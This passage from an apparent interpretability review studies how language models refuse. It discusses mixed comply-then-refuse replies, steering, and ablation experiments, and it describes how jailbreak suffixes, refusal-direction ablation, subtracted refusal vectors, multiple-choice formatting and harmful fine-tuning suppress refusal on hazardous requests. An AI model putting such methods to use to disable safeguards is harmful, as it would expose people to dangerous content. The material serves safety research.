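The fourth condition matters most and has the least evidence. Meeting it would show that a behavior has separate routes, but not that they compete. In the two-coordinate example, adding the vector (2, 1) raises the log-odds by 4 in the larger group and leaves the smaller group unchanged, although both groups contain only processes that promote the behavior. To show competition, an experimenter would also have to find a process that suppresses the behavior, weaken it, and see the anti-steerable prompts begin to move in the intended direction.

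## Responses that switch between complying and refusing

A single process can produce a reply that starts to help and then refuses, because the model's own words become part of its input as it writes. Such a reply therefore doesn't by itself show that pathways are competing, though it may seem more direct evidence than a difference between prompts because both behaviors appear in the same text.

### Four forms of mixed output

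Mixed outputs take four main forms, and the usual scoring methods hide all of them:

| Form | What the reply does | Label from a search for refusal phrases | Label from the opening words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, then refusal | Offers or begins to help, then declines | Refusal | Compliance |
| Refusal, then compliance | Declines, then provides what the user wanted | Refusal | Refusal |
| Hedge, then content | States some limitation, then answers anyway | Often refusal | Often refusal |
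| Explicit restart | Goes wrong, announces a mistake and begins again | Refusal if it apologizes, otherwise compliance | Compliance |

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, had two language models record the stance of each reply's first clause, the first place where the reply explicitly declined, and whether it had provided any of the requested content by then. The opening stance could be compliance, refusal, pushback (such as calling the request harmful) or deflection (such as sympathy or a disclaimer). A reply counted as comply-then-refuse if its first clause complied and it explicitly declined later. The two models agreed on that label for 99.3% of replies.

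The researchers started with 8,512 replies from seven unsteered models, generated with greedy decoding, that a panel of judge models had labeled as refusals. Annotators read the 766 that an automatic detector had failed to recognize as refusals in at least one run, and found 31 that complied and then refused, or 0.36% of the 8,512. In 29 of the 31, the model declined before providing any of the requested content, typically right after offering to help. The Gemma models had a stock phrasing for this, that they could help with the topic but could not create the content. In the other two replies, the model had started on the request before refusing.

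So most of these replies were refusals with a polite opening. The count may still be too low, because it leaves out any mixed reply that the judges classified as an answer. The researchers also cut off every reply at 128 tokens.

If compliance and refusal were closely matched on those 31 prompts, the model should often comply when new replies are sampled. At a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, 104 of 310 new replies (about a third) were coherent and did not refuse. The rate was similar for the other refusals that the detector had missed, so a mixed reply was no better a sign that compliance and refusal were closely matched than any other unusual opening.

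A short token limit hides a switch if the reply is cut off before the switch happens. In the 31 replies, the refusal began a median of 22 tokens in, so a limit of 20 tokens would have made at least half of them look like plain compliance.

A short output limit can also hide a steering effect. In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu (2026) steered a single neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that makes the model multiply when a prompt asks it to add. The switch to multiplication never appeared within the first six tokens at any of 13 doses, and it first appeared at eight tokens. With a six-token limit, the dose-response curve would have been flat at zero.

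Liu also steered a neuron in Qwen3-4B that switches replies from English to Chinese. Near the lowest effective dose, it took 96 tokens for half of the replies to switch. As the dose rose slightly, that delay fell to 24 tokens, then 8, 3 and 1. Checking only the first 20 tokens of each reply would make the neuron appear to need a higher dose than it does.

### Refusals and hedges followed by an answer

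Replies that open like a refusal and then do the task are more common when a prompt contains contradictory instructions. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave eight models ordinary tasks in which the system prompt and the user asked for incompatible formats, languages or styles. They tagged refusals followed by content separately from bare refusals. These are the rates for the four unsteered models that refused most:

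| Model | Refusal-style opening, then content | Bare refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.2% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.9% | 0.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.0% | 0.0% |

A simple count of refusals would combine the two columns, even though three-quarters of the refusal-style openings in Llama-3.1-8B were followed by content. These replies don't necessarily show a switch from refusing to complying either, because declining one instruction and following the other is a consistent response when the two conflict.

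The researchers also steered Llama-3.1-8B toward obeying the system prompt. In one example, the system prompt required the reply to begin with "Hello", while the user asked for "Greetings" and an explanation of photosynthesis. Without steering, the model opened with "Greetings" and explained photosynthesis in about 400 words. With steering, it opened with "Hello", said it couldn't engage in conversation, and then gave a shorter explanation anyway.

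The score for this reply depends on how it is judged. Checking the first word would count it as successful steering, searching for refusal phrases would probably count it as a refusal, and checking for an explanation of photosynthesis would count it as compliance.

The hedge could mean that steering partly activated a refusal process, or it could come from the word "Hello", which makes a remark about conversation more likely. One example isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. To test the second, an experimenter could force an unsteered model to begin with "Hello" and see whether similar hedges appear. Balp-Straffon and colleagues note that strong steering sometimes produces shorter, repetitive or refusal-like text, so the experimenter would also need a matched random control to show that the hedge was related to the chosen direction.

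### How a few words can carry a reply

The single-gain account needs only one addition to produce mixed outputs. The starting log-odds b must depend on the text written so far as well as on the prompt:

log-odds of refusing next = b(prompt, text so far) + kα.

Suppose an unsteered model can turn to refusal only at the start of a sentence. Its log-odds of refusing begin at −4, and each harmful sentence already in the reply adds 2, because the text makes the nature of the request clearer:

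| Harmful sentences already written | Log-odds of refusing next | Probability of refusing next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% |
| 1 | −2 | 12% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 88% |

This model refuses at once only 2% of the time. In 93% of replies it complies at first and then refuses by the fourth sentence, even though a single score determines every decision. The text already written can also make refusal less likely. If each helpful sentence lowered the log-odds of refusing, a reply would tend to continue as it began.

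Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly shapes a model's first few output tokens. Howard and colleagues cite this result to support detecting refusals from a reply's opening, and their own comparison of decoding methods shows how much those tokens can affect a reply.

One of the methods, SafeDecoding, uses a second model with extra safety training to help choose the first two tokens. The original model then writes the rest by itself. Howard and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B at a high temperature, using harmful and harmless prompts from the benchmark JailbreakBench:

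| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 86% | 88% |
| SafeDecoding on the first two tokens | 99.7% | 34% |

When SafeDecoding changed two tokens, the model stopped answering most of the harmless prompts it would normally have answered. Greedy decoding also removes the randomness from those two tokens, but the model still answered 89% of the harmless prompts under it, so the drop comes from which tokens SafeDecoding chose.

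The opening is only one influence on whether a reply refuses. On harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 cut the share of replies with a stock refusal opening from 72.5% to 47.3%. But the share of coherent replies that did not refuse rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%. Most of the replies that lost the stock opening still refused, but with different wording, presumably because the harmful prompt was still part of the input.

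In all seven models, the activation at the last prompt token also predicts whether the model will refuse, before it has written anything. Given one prompt that the model would refuse and one that it would answer, a simple classifier using this activation would score the refused prompt higher more than 99% of the time. The prompt therefore largely determines how the reply is likely to begin, and the opening then helps to determine the rest.

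Changes in internal activity partway through a reply are risky to interpret, because a refusal feature that rises or falls may be tracking the wording rather than competition between pathways that determines the reply. Howard and colleagues tracked a late-layer SAE feature associated with refusal in Qwen2.5-7B, using replies sampled from the same set of harmful prompts without steering. The feature was active at 56% of the first four token positions when a reply repeated the model's usual refusal opening, but at only 26% when the model refused in different words.

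### A refusal that waits for a new sentence

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a prompt that led Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, to switch from complying to refusing. The prompt hid a dangerous word in a simple code. The model decoded the word and began to give the instructions the user wanted. After finishing a sentence, it began the next one with a refusal to provide detailed instructions.

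Anthropic's researchers traced how features inside the model influenced one another and the output. They found that the model had identified the request as dangerous well before it refused. In the meantime, features that promote correct grammar and consistency with earlier text led it to finish the sentence. Once the sentence was complete, their influence weakened and the model refused.

Text conditioning explains part of this. The dangerous word was not written plainly in the prompt and first appeared in the model's own output, so the reply added new evidence about what the user was asking for. That can explain why the model didn't refuse from the first word, but not why the refusal came later than the recognition. This unexplained delay makes the case more informative than a reply that merely changes course.

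A single score can still delay a refusal until the end of a sentence. Suppose recognizing the danger adds 4 to the log-odds of starting a refusal, and being in the middle of a sentence subtracts 8. The log-odds are then −4 within the sentence, which gives about a 2% chance of refusing at each token, and 4 at the start of the next sentence, which gives about a 98% chance. As in the earlier lock example, opposing contributions to one score do not amount to competing pathways. To show that the pathways are separate, an experimenter would have to change the pressure to finish the sentence without changing the recognition of danger, and vice versa.

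The tracing identifies different features for the two influences, which makes that kind of separation plausible. But Anthropic cautions that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and that some of the mechanisms it reveals may be artifacts of the tools.

Interventions provide stronger evidence than tracing. When Anthropic's researchers studied how the same model writes rhymes, they removed the concept of the rhyming word it had planned, and the model ended the line with a different rhyme. Anthropic's account of the delayed refusal describes the traced influences but no such intervention.

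Two experiments would test the explanation directly. The first would weaken the grammar and consistency features in mid-sentence, which should make the refusal come earlier, even if it interrupted the sentence. The second would insert an early full stop without editing the activations. If the model then refused immediately, that would show that the sentence boundary in the text is enough to allow the refusal. If both predictions held, they would suggest that the full stop works by reducing the activity of those features.

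### Restarts under off-topic steering

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* used steering to induce explicit restarts and then tested what caused them. The researchers asked five models to explain ordinary tasks, such as organizing a closet, while boosting an unrelated SAE feature at every generated token. For each feature, they looked for a boost at which first attempts averaged 30 out of 100 for relevance. A judge model divided each reply into attempts, counting a new one only after an explicit statement that the reply was starting over.

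In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate probability while a feature for body positions was boosted. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. The judge scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75. Steering still affected the second attempt, which included a stray reference to a law of optics.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies. In 3.8% of all the replies, or about half of those with restarts, the final attempt scored higher than the first. The four smaller models, from the Llama and Gemma families, restarted in at most 1.2% of replies. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials pooled across models. Steering vectors made from Wikipedia articles produced successful restarts in 3.6% of replies, so the effect does not depend on SAE features.

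Restarts were most common at intermediate doses. In the sweep of ten doses, they peaked at the 2.7% mentioned earlier, slightly below the dose at which first attempts averaged 30. This peak is lower than 7.4% because the sweep boosted every feature by the same amount at each dose, which was too much for some features and too little for others. It is also imprecise, since it represents only six of roughly 226 replies.

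Corrections could peak at intermediate steering strengths without two competing processes, because weak steering gives the model little to correct and strong steering leaves it unable to write a coherent correction.

The researchers then searched for features involved in restarting. They paired the model's unsteered replies with either the correct prompts or the wrong ones, and selected 26 features whose activity differed between the two. Setting all 26 to zero during steering had these effects:

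| Features set to zero | Replies with a restart | Replies with a successful restart |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| The 26 selected features | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Random features with similar activity | 7.9% | 4.2% |

The restart rate fell by 25%, while the quality of first attempts barely changed. The random control makes a general disturbance an unlikely explanation, so the selected features seem to contribute to restarting.

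However, the 26 features don't look like a simple error detector. Eighteen were more active on off-topic text and eight on on-topic text. On 20 new prompts, ablating only the 18 lowered the restart rate from 9.6% to 5.4%, and ablating only the eight lowered it to 4.6%. Ablating all 26 lowered it to 5.9%, no further than ablating either group alone. Small differences between these rates mean little, because each condition had only about 239 replies. But an error detector should depend mainly on the features that respond to errors, and ablating the other eight reduced restarts about as much. The researchers do not claim to have found a monitoring circuit.

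How often a model restarts is also partly separate from how often its restarts succeed. Llama-3.3-70B's restart rate rose from 7.4% to 31.7% when it was prompted to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, but each restart was about as likely to succeed as before. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts without making them more successful. Words that announce a correction are therefore weak evidence that the model can correct itself effectively.

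### Testing whether the text triggers the restart

A restart might occur because the model detects the steering inside its activations, or because it reads the off-topic words it has already written. The researchers separated these explanations with a prefill control, in which the experimenter writes the opening of a reply and lets the model continue. They took the first part of a steered, off-topic reply and gave it to the same model with steering switched off:

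| Off-topic opening supplied | Replies | Replies with a restart |
|---|---|---|
| 500 characters | 200 | 7.0% |
| 1,100 characters | 192 | 13.5% |
| 1,500 characters | 177 | 11.3% |
| 2,000 characters | 109 | 11.9% |

On the same prompts, the continuously steered model restarted in only 2% to 3% of replies. This is below its overall rate of 7.4% because the comparison used prompts where that model had stayed off topic long enough to supply an opening. About 95% of the unsteered model's restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% of the steered model's.

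Off-topic text was therefore enough to trigger a restart even with no steering to detect. Continuing to steer made restarts rarer and less successful. These results also change how we should interpret the ablation, because an internal mechanism can contribute to a restart even when the text triggers it. The 26 ablated features were 4.4 times as active during off-topic text as in replies that never needed correcting, so they may be part of how the model processes its own mistakes.

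What happens after the restart is harder to explain, because the steering continues and yet the model often stays on topic. The researchers tested this with a matched-prefix control based on 447 restart episodes. They compared the text that followed the model's own restarts with steered continuations of an ordinary on-topic passage of the same length. Scores are for relevance, on a different scale from the earlier ones:

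| Steered text | Mean relevance score |
|---|---|
| No prefix | 8.7 |
| Continuation after an on-topic passage of matched length | 30.4 |
| Text after the model's own restart | 54.5 |

The on-topic passage raised the score by about 22 points, and the model's own restart raised it by about 46. The researchers conclude that recent on-topic text explains roughly half of the recovery. They leave open whether the other half comes from an internal mechanism or from the restart's wording, since saying that the previous attempt was wrong may guide the model better than an ordinary passage does.

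The comparison probably overstates the unexplained half. The study counts an episode as resistance only if the final attempt scores higher than the first, so the text after the restart was selected for having gone well, while the new continuations in the middle row were not. A fairer test would cut each reply right after the restart phrase, generate many new steered continuations from there, and count all of them. Some advantage might remain, but it would probably be smaller than 24 points.

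These experiments also concern steering toward irrelevant topics. Restarts and refusals need not use the same features, because a restart brings the model back to the user's request and a refusal turns it away. The researchers list steering toward harmful content as future work.

### Switching the steering off partway through

A language model reads its own earlier output as it writes, so a steered behavior can continue after the steering stops without any lasting change inside the network. Persistence alone therefore doesn't show that the model has settled into a second internal state. In the frog egg cells described earlier, by contrast, a feedback loop maintained two such states.

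Liu tested this with the language and arithmetic neurons by releasing the steering during a reply. The two behaviors responded differently:

| Steered behavior | Share still showing it after release |
|---|---|
| Multiplying instead of adding | 8% to 33% |
| Writing in Chinese instead of English | 83% to 100% |

In these figures, the language switch persists like a stable state and the arithmetic switch does not. The Chinese text already in the reply is enough to explain this persistence, without supposing that the neuron put the model into a lasting internal state. When Liu gave the unsteered language model a reply that already began in Chinese, it continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts, compared with none of 12 when the reply began in the usual way. Liu calls this effect in-context momentum.

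This control matters because transformers usually store some of the activations computed for earlier tokens and reuse them when generating later ones, so steering can still influence the reply after it is turned off. Processing the same text again in an unsteered model removes that influence. If the behavior persists only with the original stored activations, it depends on them. If it also persists after reprocessing, as the Chinese replies did, the text alone is enough to sustain it.

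A claim that a model has two stable internal states needs a control for the text the model has already written, even when the dose-response curve seems to support the claim. Suppose an experimenter raises the dose during a long reply until the model switches to Chinese, then lowers it again. The model may keep writing in Chinese at doses too low to have made it switch, so the upward and downward curves will differ. Physicists and biologists often treat such a difference, called hysteresis, as a sign of two stable states, but in a language model the Chinese text already in the reply is enough to cause it. To look for a second internal state, the experimenter would have to replace that text with the same neutral passage at every dose and check whether the curves still differ.

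Liu tested only one neuron per behavior and about a dozen prompts, so the results give little indication of how often steered behaviors persist. But they do show that persistence alone is poor evidence for a second state.

### Which switches survive the text explanation

The persistence of Chinese and the decision to restart no longer count as evidence of competing pathways, because an unsteered model reproduced both from text alone. Most of the comply-then-refuse replies in Howard and colleagues' data don't need that explanation, since the model had offered help but not begun to give it. The photosynthesis hedge remains untested.

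The model often went back to adding when the steering stopped, so the multiplication depended on continued steering. This shows that the text already written doesn't always determine what the model does next. But a single control predicts the same thing, because removing kα returns the log-odds to whatever the prompt and text favor.

The two stronger candidates are Llama-3.3-70B's recovery after a restart and Claude 3.5 Haiku's delayed refusal. Llama's recovery may exceed what recent text can explain, but the size of the excess is doubtful and the behavior isn't refusal. Claude's refusal is the better case because the tracing found recognition of danger and pressure to finish the sentence at the same time. The evidence comes from those traced features, since the reply alone would look the same if a single score had risen at the full stop.

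An experimenter can check any other mixed reply by stopping it just before the switch and running the same text at several steering doses. If the log-odds of refusing do not change, steering has no direct influence at that point, and any effect it had on the switch came through the text already generated. If they do change, steering is still acting on something inside the model, and the experimenter still has to find out whether that is one quantity or two that can be altered separately.

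## Experiments that separate the pathways inside the model

The competing-pathways account requires processes that an experimenter can alter separately. The usual evidence for this is a double dissociation, in which one intervention changes outcome A but not outcome B, and another changes B but not A. The first result alone could mean that A is easier to disrupt than B, and the second rules that out.

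Even a perfect double dissociation doesn't establish two complete mechanisms. In the earlier s + c − 3 model, setting the harm signal s to zero removes only refusals of harmful requests, and setting the impossibility signal c to zero removes only refusals of impossible ones. But both signals feed one refusal mechanism, and each ablation removes one of its inputs.

Ablations at other points in the network can tell the possible arrangements apart:

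| Arrangement | Ablating an early signal | Ablating a late component |
|---|---|---|
| Two detectors, one refusal mechanism | Removes one kind of refusal | Can remove both kinds at once |
| Two complete refusal circuits | Removes one kind of refusal | Still removes only one kind |
| A refusal process and a compliance process | Lowers or raises refusal, depending on which process it feeds | Lowers or raises refusal, depending on which process it belongs to |

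Only the last arrangement contains competition. In the first two, everything pushes toward refusal.

### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last formatting token before the reply, in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. Both positions come late enough to carry information about the whole instruction.

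Prompts that a model handles wrongly show what each token position encodes. The researchers took harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused, and measured whether their activations lay closer to those of refused harmful requests or of answered harmless ones. The activations grouped mostly by whether the request was harmful at the end of the instruction, and mostly by whether the model would refuse at the last formatting token. Removing the formatting tokens lowered Llama-3's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 59%.

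The researchers then built a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. Adding either one made Llama-3 refuse harmless requests, up to 94% of the time with the harmfulness direction and up to 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. In Llama-2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

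To separate the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions, the team asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

The first result is more informative because the same vector produced refusals in ordinary conversation but moved the model away from "No" here, so it can't simply make negative words more likely. The second result has a simpler possible explanation, because "No" is itself a typical refusal word. Suppose the refusal direction adds 2 to the log-odds of "Certainly" by making a request seem more harmful, but subtracts 5 by favoring refusal words. The answer would stay at "No" even though the model's assessment of harm had changed. Neutral answer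 labels would avoid this problem.

Harmfulness and refusal seem to be separate quantities, but they probably belong to one pathway. Recognizing harm normally leads to refusal, so the harmfulness direction may act at an earlier stage of the same process. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusal, seem to interrupt that process at different points. Zhao and colleagues found that some adversarial suffixes and prompt templates weakened the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. Some persuasive rewordings weakened both signals.

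Zhao and colleagues found that after training on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, a model accepted new harmful requests, although neither its harmfulness signal nor its refusal signal changed much. This result does not cleanly separate the two stages. The training may have changed how later stages use these signals, and neither signal alone is enough to predict what a fine-tuned model will do.

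### Why right angles do not prove independence

Two perpendicular directions can affect each other because later layers mix them. Suppose an activation is (2, 2), and the next layer adds half of the second coordinate to the first, giving (3, 2). If an experimenter ablates the second coordinate before that layer, the layer receives (2, 0) and outputs (2, 0). The first coordinate of the output is now 2 instead of 3, although the experimenter ablated only the second.

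Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions by optimization rather than by averaging activations. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and ablating it made the model answer harmful ones, with as little effect as possible on ordinary replies. They also found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. A cone here is a set of perpendicular directions for which every mixture in non-negative proportions also controls refusal.

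These cones show that more than one direction can control refusal, but they can't reveal competition. The researchers searched only for directions that promote refusal, and they excluded negative proportions because those could introduce opposing effects.

The team next searched for directions that met its stricter standard of representational independence. Gemma 2 2B answered more harmful requests with each additional independent direction they ablated. Ablating four or more worked better than ablating the ordinary difference-of-means direction, though the gains then diminished. Ablating several difference-of-means directions from different layers brought no such improvement.

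Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. Their experiment makes it unlikely that they found the same direction several times. But removing more signals would also lower refusal step by step if the model added them all into one score. The test also doesn't establish full independence, because the optimization penalized changes only at the last token position. Two directions could interact elsewhere in the prompt, or both affect a later component that neither measurement covers.

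Prompt text alone can also weaken at least one of these directions. When the researchers added optimized suffixes to harmful prompts, the first independent direction appeared much more weakly in the activations. The model then complied 36% of the time, about as often as it did when they ablated that direction.

### Two kinds of refusal in Gemma

The clearest attempt at a double dissociation comes from Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*. They compared requests for harmful content with self-reference requests, such as asking a model to reveal its system prompt. For each kind, they selected the 250 SAE features at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B that best distinguished it from ordinary questions, and set those features to zero:

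| Features ablated | Harmful-content refusals | Self-reference refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful-content set | 55% | 100% |
| Self-reference set | 95% | 35% |

Ablating random features left refusal at its baseline, and the model refused none of the ordinary questions in any condition.

Each rate comes from about 20 prompts, so one prompt moves it by five percentage points. The true rate behind the 55% could plausibly be from about 34% to 74%, and the one behind the 35% from about 18% to 57%. The pattern is still too large to dismiss as noise, since one ablation removed nine of 20 harmful-content refusals and the other removed one.

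The method of counting refusals is a bigger problem, because the rates in the table come from a program that looks for phrases typical of refusals. A language model that judged the 20 self-reference replies found that the self-reference ablation reduced formal refusals from 13 to 8 but increased deflections from 7 to 10, so 18 replies were still refusals or deflections. Average compliance on a 0–5 scale rose by only 0.20 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.55). The harmful-content ablation had a clearer effect on harmful requests, raising compliance by 0.85 (interval 0.30 to 1.50).

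One half of the double dissociation concerns whether the model withholds an answer, while the other mostly concerns how it declines. The self-reference features could control how the model speaks without controlling a separate decision to refuse.

Khindkar and Povarova recognize that either two circuits or two classifiers feeding one refusal mechanism could produce their table. To decide, they repeated the ablations at layers 9 and 31. Ablating the harmful-content set had almost no effect at layer 9 but strong effects at layers 20 and 31. Ablating the self-reference set raised compliance by 0.35, 0.20 and 0.20 at layers 9, 20 and 31. They take these different profiles as evidence for two circuits.

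That inference is weak. The self-reference effects are so small that their apparent steadiness could be due to chance, at least at layer 20, where the interval includes zero. Two detectors might also finish computing at different depths and still feed the same refusal mechanism.

The late-layer result fits the shared mechanism better. At layer 31, ablating the harmful-content set raised compliance by 0.75 on harmful requests and by 0.65 on self-reference requests. The interval for self-reference requests runs from 0.05 to 1.35, so the size of the overlap is uncertain. Still, many of the strongest features at that layer relate to apologies and warnings, while those at layer 9 mostly relate to procedures such as step-by-step guides. We would expect this if the model used the same mechanism to write refusals made for different reasons. The ablations by Joad and colleagues, which removed safety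 refusals more readily than other kinds, can be interpreted the same way.

### Changing the wording of a refusal

The same study contains a dose-response curve for the wording of refusals. Khindkar and Povarova added a harmful-content direction while Gemma answered ten self-reference prompts, and counted words and phrases related to safety:

| Dose α | Safety terms per 100 tokens |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 |
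| 0.5 | 3.95 |
| 1.0 | 7.11 |
| 1.5 | 9.50 |
| 2.0 | 10.37 |

Random directions of matched size gave 1.13 to 2.16. The refusal rate stayed above 80% at every dose, and the text remained coherent. When asked for its safety guidelines, the unsteered model introduced itself as an AI assistant, while the model steered at dose 2 declined to give information that could harm others.

The curve shows that steering can change what a refusal says while the model goes on refusing, but it doesn't rule out an effect on the decision to refuse. The phrase-based refusal rate was already 100% without steering, so it couldn't rise if steering pushed the model further toward refusal. The example also suggests some change in the decision, since a deflection became an explicit refusal. Part of the rise in safety terms reflects more formulaic refusals rather than more talk of danger, because the list of terms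 includes "I cannot provide".

The reverse experiment had a much smaller effect. Adding the self-reference direction to harmful requests raised the rate of phrases such as "language model" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. The doses of the two directions were nearly equal, so dose can't explain the gap. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the harmful-content direction raised safety terms from 1.72 to 6.37 at dose 1, but the count then fell as outputs began to break down.

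Adding the harmful-content features to 50 ordinary questions made the model refuse eight of them, once on the grounds that learning Spanish could be dangerous. Adding the self-reference features produced seven deflections, in which the model typically described itself as a language model. Random features produced no refusals in 150 trials. Either set can therefore start a refusal, and the reason the model gives depends on which set was added. This supports the idea that refusal has two inputs, but it doesn't settle how much of the model's computation they share.

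### Do answer letters suppress refusal?

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing competition, because the researchers ablated components that promote an answer and then measured refusal. They asked each of 3,668 benchmark questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity twice, once with four lettered options and once as an open question. Llama-3.1-8B almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even when it refused the open version most of the time.

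The team used a tuned lens to estimate at which layers each response formed. A tuned lens is a small trained map that translates the activation at any layer into a prediction of the next token. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18. On open questions, the probability of "I", which began 99.5% of the model's refusals, rose gradually from about layer 11 to layer 25.

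Refusal on open questions therefore starts to build at an earlier layer than the answer letter does on multiple-choice questions, although the letter rises faster. On multiple-choice questions, the refusal token stayed near zero at every layer, even before the letter's jump. The lenses may exaggerate this difference, because the researchers trained a separate one for each format, and the training prompts for the multiple-choice lens almost always end in a letter.

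For a causal test, they ranked attention heads, the small units that move information between tokens, by how strongly each one promoted the letters A to D. They then ablated the top ten in Llama, on questions that the model usually refused in open form but answered correctly in multiple-choice form:

| Heads ablated | Probability of the correct letter | Probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.77 | 0.007–0.008 |
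| Top ten letter-promoting heads | 0.64–0.65 | About 0.05 |

Ablating random heads from the same layers had little effect.

Epifantsev and colleagues interpret the result as direct evidence that selecting a letter competes with refusing. The log-odds of "I" rise by a sizeable 1.9 or so, yet the model would still begin with "I" only one time in 20. The softmax alone could also produce a rise of this size, because all tokens share a total probability of 1. Suppose the four letters start with a combined probability of 97%, and the ablation lowers their scores equally. If the correct letter falls from 77% to 64.5%, the four letters fall to about 81% combined, and all other tokens rise from 3% to about 19%. The probability of "I" then rises from 0.75% to about 4.7%, even though its score hasn't changed.

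Every token competes with every other in this sense, so the result could occur without a letter process that suppresses a refusal process. A stronger test would compare ablation's effect on "I" with its effect on neutral openings such as "The". If ablation raised "I" much more than the others, it would have released something specific to refusal.

The location of the ablated heads also limits what they can explain. They are in layers 24 to 31, well after the letter answer has become dominant. At layer 11, activations for questions that Llama usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction in open form, but only about 0.035 in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. Information flows forward through the layers, so the ablated heads can't cause this difference, and something earlier must keep the refusal signal weak.

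The instruction to give only a letter is a good candidate. Adding it to questions that already had lettered options lowered the probability of "I" from about 0.5 to 0.05. Adding a sentence that described the task as multiple choice had much less effect. The instruction might suppress refusal, or the refusal signal might never form because the prompt no longer asks for an explanation. Removing the letter-promoting heads can't distinguish these possibilities.

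Head ablation also did not restore refusal in Qwen3-8B, where the answer letter was much harder to displace. The study shows convincingly that multiple-choice scores can miss refusal, but it gives only weak evidence that one internal process suppresses another.

### What carries a steering vector to the output

Circuit studies follow a steering vector through the layers after the point where the experimenter adds it. They treat the model as a network of components joined by edges, where each edge passes one component's output to a later component. A circuit is a set of edges sufficient to reproduce an effect.

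In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) asked whether refusal vectors built in different ways use the same circuit. They compared three vectors, each added at the same layer: a difference-of-means vector, one trained to predict suitable replies, and one trained to prefer one reply over another. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42.

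The circuits for the different steering vectors nevertheless overlapped heavily. A larger circuit for one vector contained roughly 90% or more of the edges in a smaller circuit for another. A circuit found with one vector also reproduced most of the effect of the others, while random circuits twice the size reproduced less than 10%. About a tenth of the edges was enough to reproduce 85% of the steering effect on the models' next-token preferences.

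This finding helps explain why different steering vectors can produce similar dose-response curves. The vectors may point in different directions yet act through the same later components. The finding supports a shared control, although all three vectors had the same purpose. The study doesn't show whether vectors for unclear or impossible requests would use that circuit too.

An attention head determines which earlier tokens to draw on and what information to copy from them. Cheng and colleagues also found that steering works mainly by changing the copied information. Keeping the choice of tokens the same as without steering weakened the steering effect by an average of 8.8%, while doing this for the copied information weakened it by 64%. Steering therefore seems to work without redirecting the model's attention to different parts of the prompt.

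In Gemma, head 6 in layer 17 worked against the steering by removing concepts related to harm and refusal that other heads added. These components oppose each other, but the head needn't belong to a pathway for compliance. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the opposition is an inefficiency, in which representing a concept in some heads forces its opposite into others. Ablating the head at several steering doses would show whether it affects the midpoint of the response curve.

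Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, carried out a similar analysis on whole replies from Qwen2.5-7B. They subtracted a refusal vector at layer 15 while the model answered 64 harmful prompts. A graph of 8,000 edges, or 4.12% of the candidates, carried most of the effect:

| How steering reaches the output | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| No steering | 98.4% |
| Steering through the whole model | 3.1% |
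| Steering through the selected graph only | 9.4% |
| Steering through a random graph of matched size | 98.4% |
| Steering with the selected graph removed | 98.4% |

The selected graph preserved 93.4% of the change in refusal, and removing it blocked steering completely. But the researchers stress that the graph that carries steering may differ from the one the model uses when it refuses without intervention. An added vector might act through connections that normally matter little.

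In the sycophancy experiments, a compact graph carried almost all of the effect of steering at layer 20. Steering through this graph alone lowered the average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 39.4, compared with 38.7 through the whole model. The researchers then gave the model paired instructions to be sycophantic or not, and swapped parts of its internal state between the two runs. Swapping only the component along the steering direction removed 30% of the difference that the instructions made to its preferred answers. Swapping everything except that component removed 49%, and swapping the whole state removed 81%. Steering therefore roughly halved the sycophancy score through a direction that accounted for less than a third of the instructions' effect.

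Refusal seems to depend more heavily on one direction. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu ablated 3,000 edges that feed into the refusal direction before layer 15, which lowered the log-odds of refusal from 4.9 to −9.7. Restoring only the activation's component along that direction raised the log-odds to 4.1. This recovered 94% of the drop, so hardly any of the ablation's effect had reached the output by another route.

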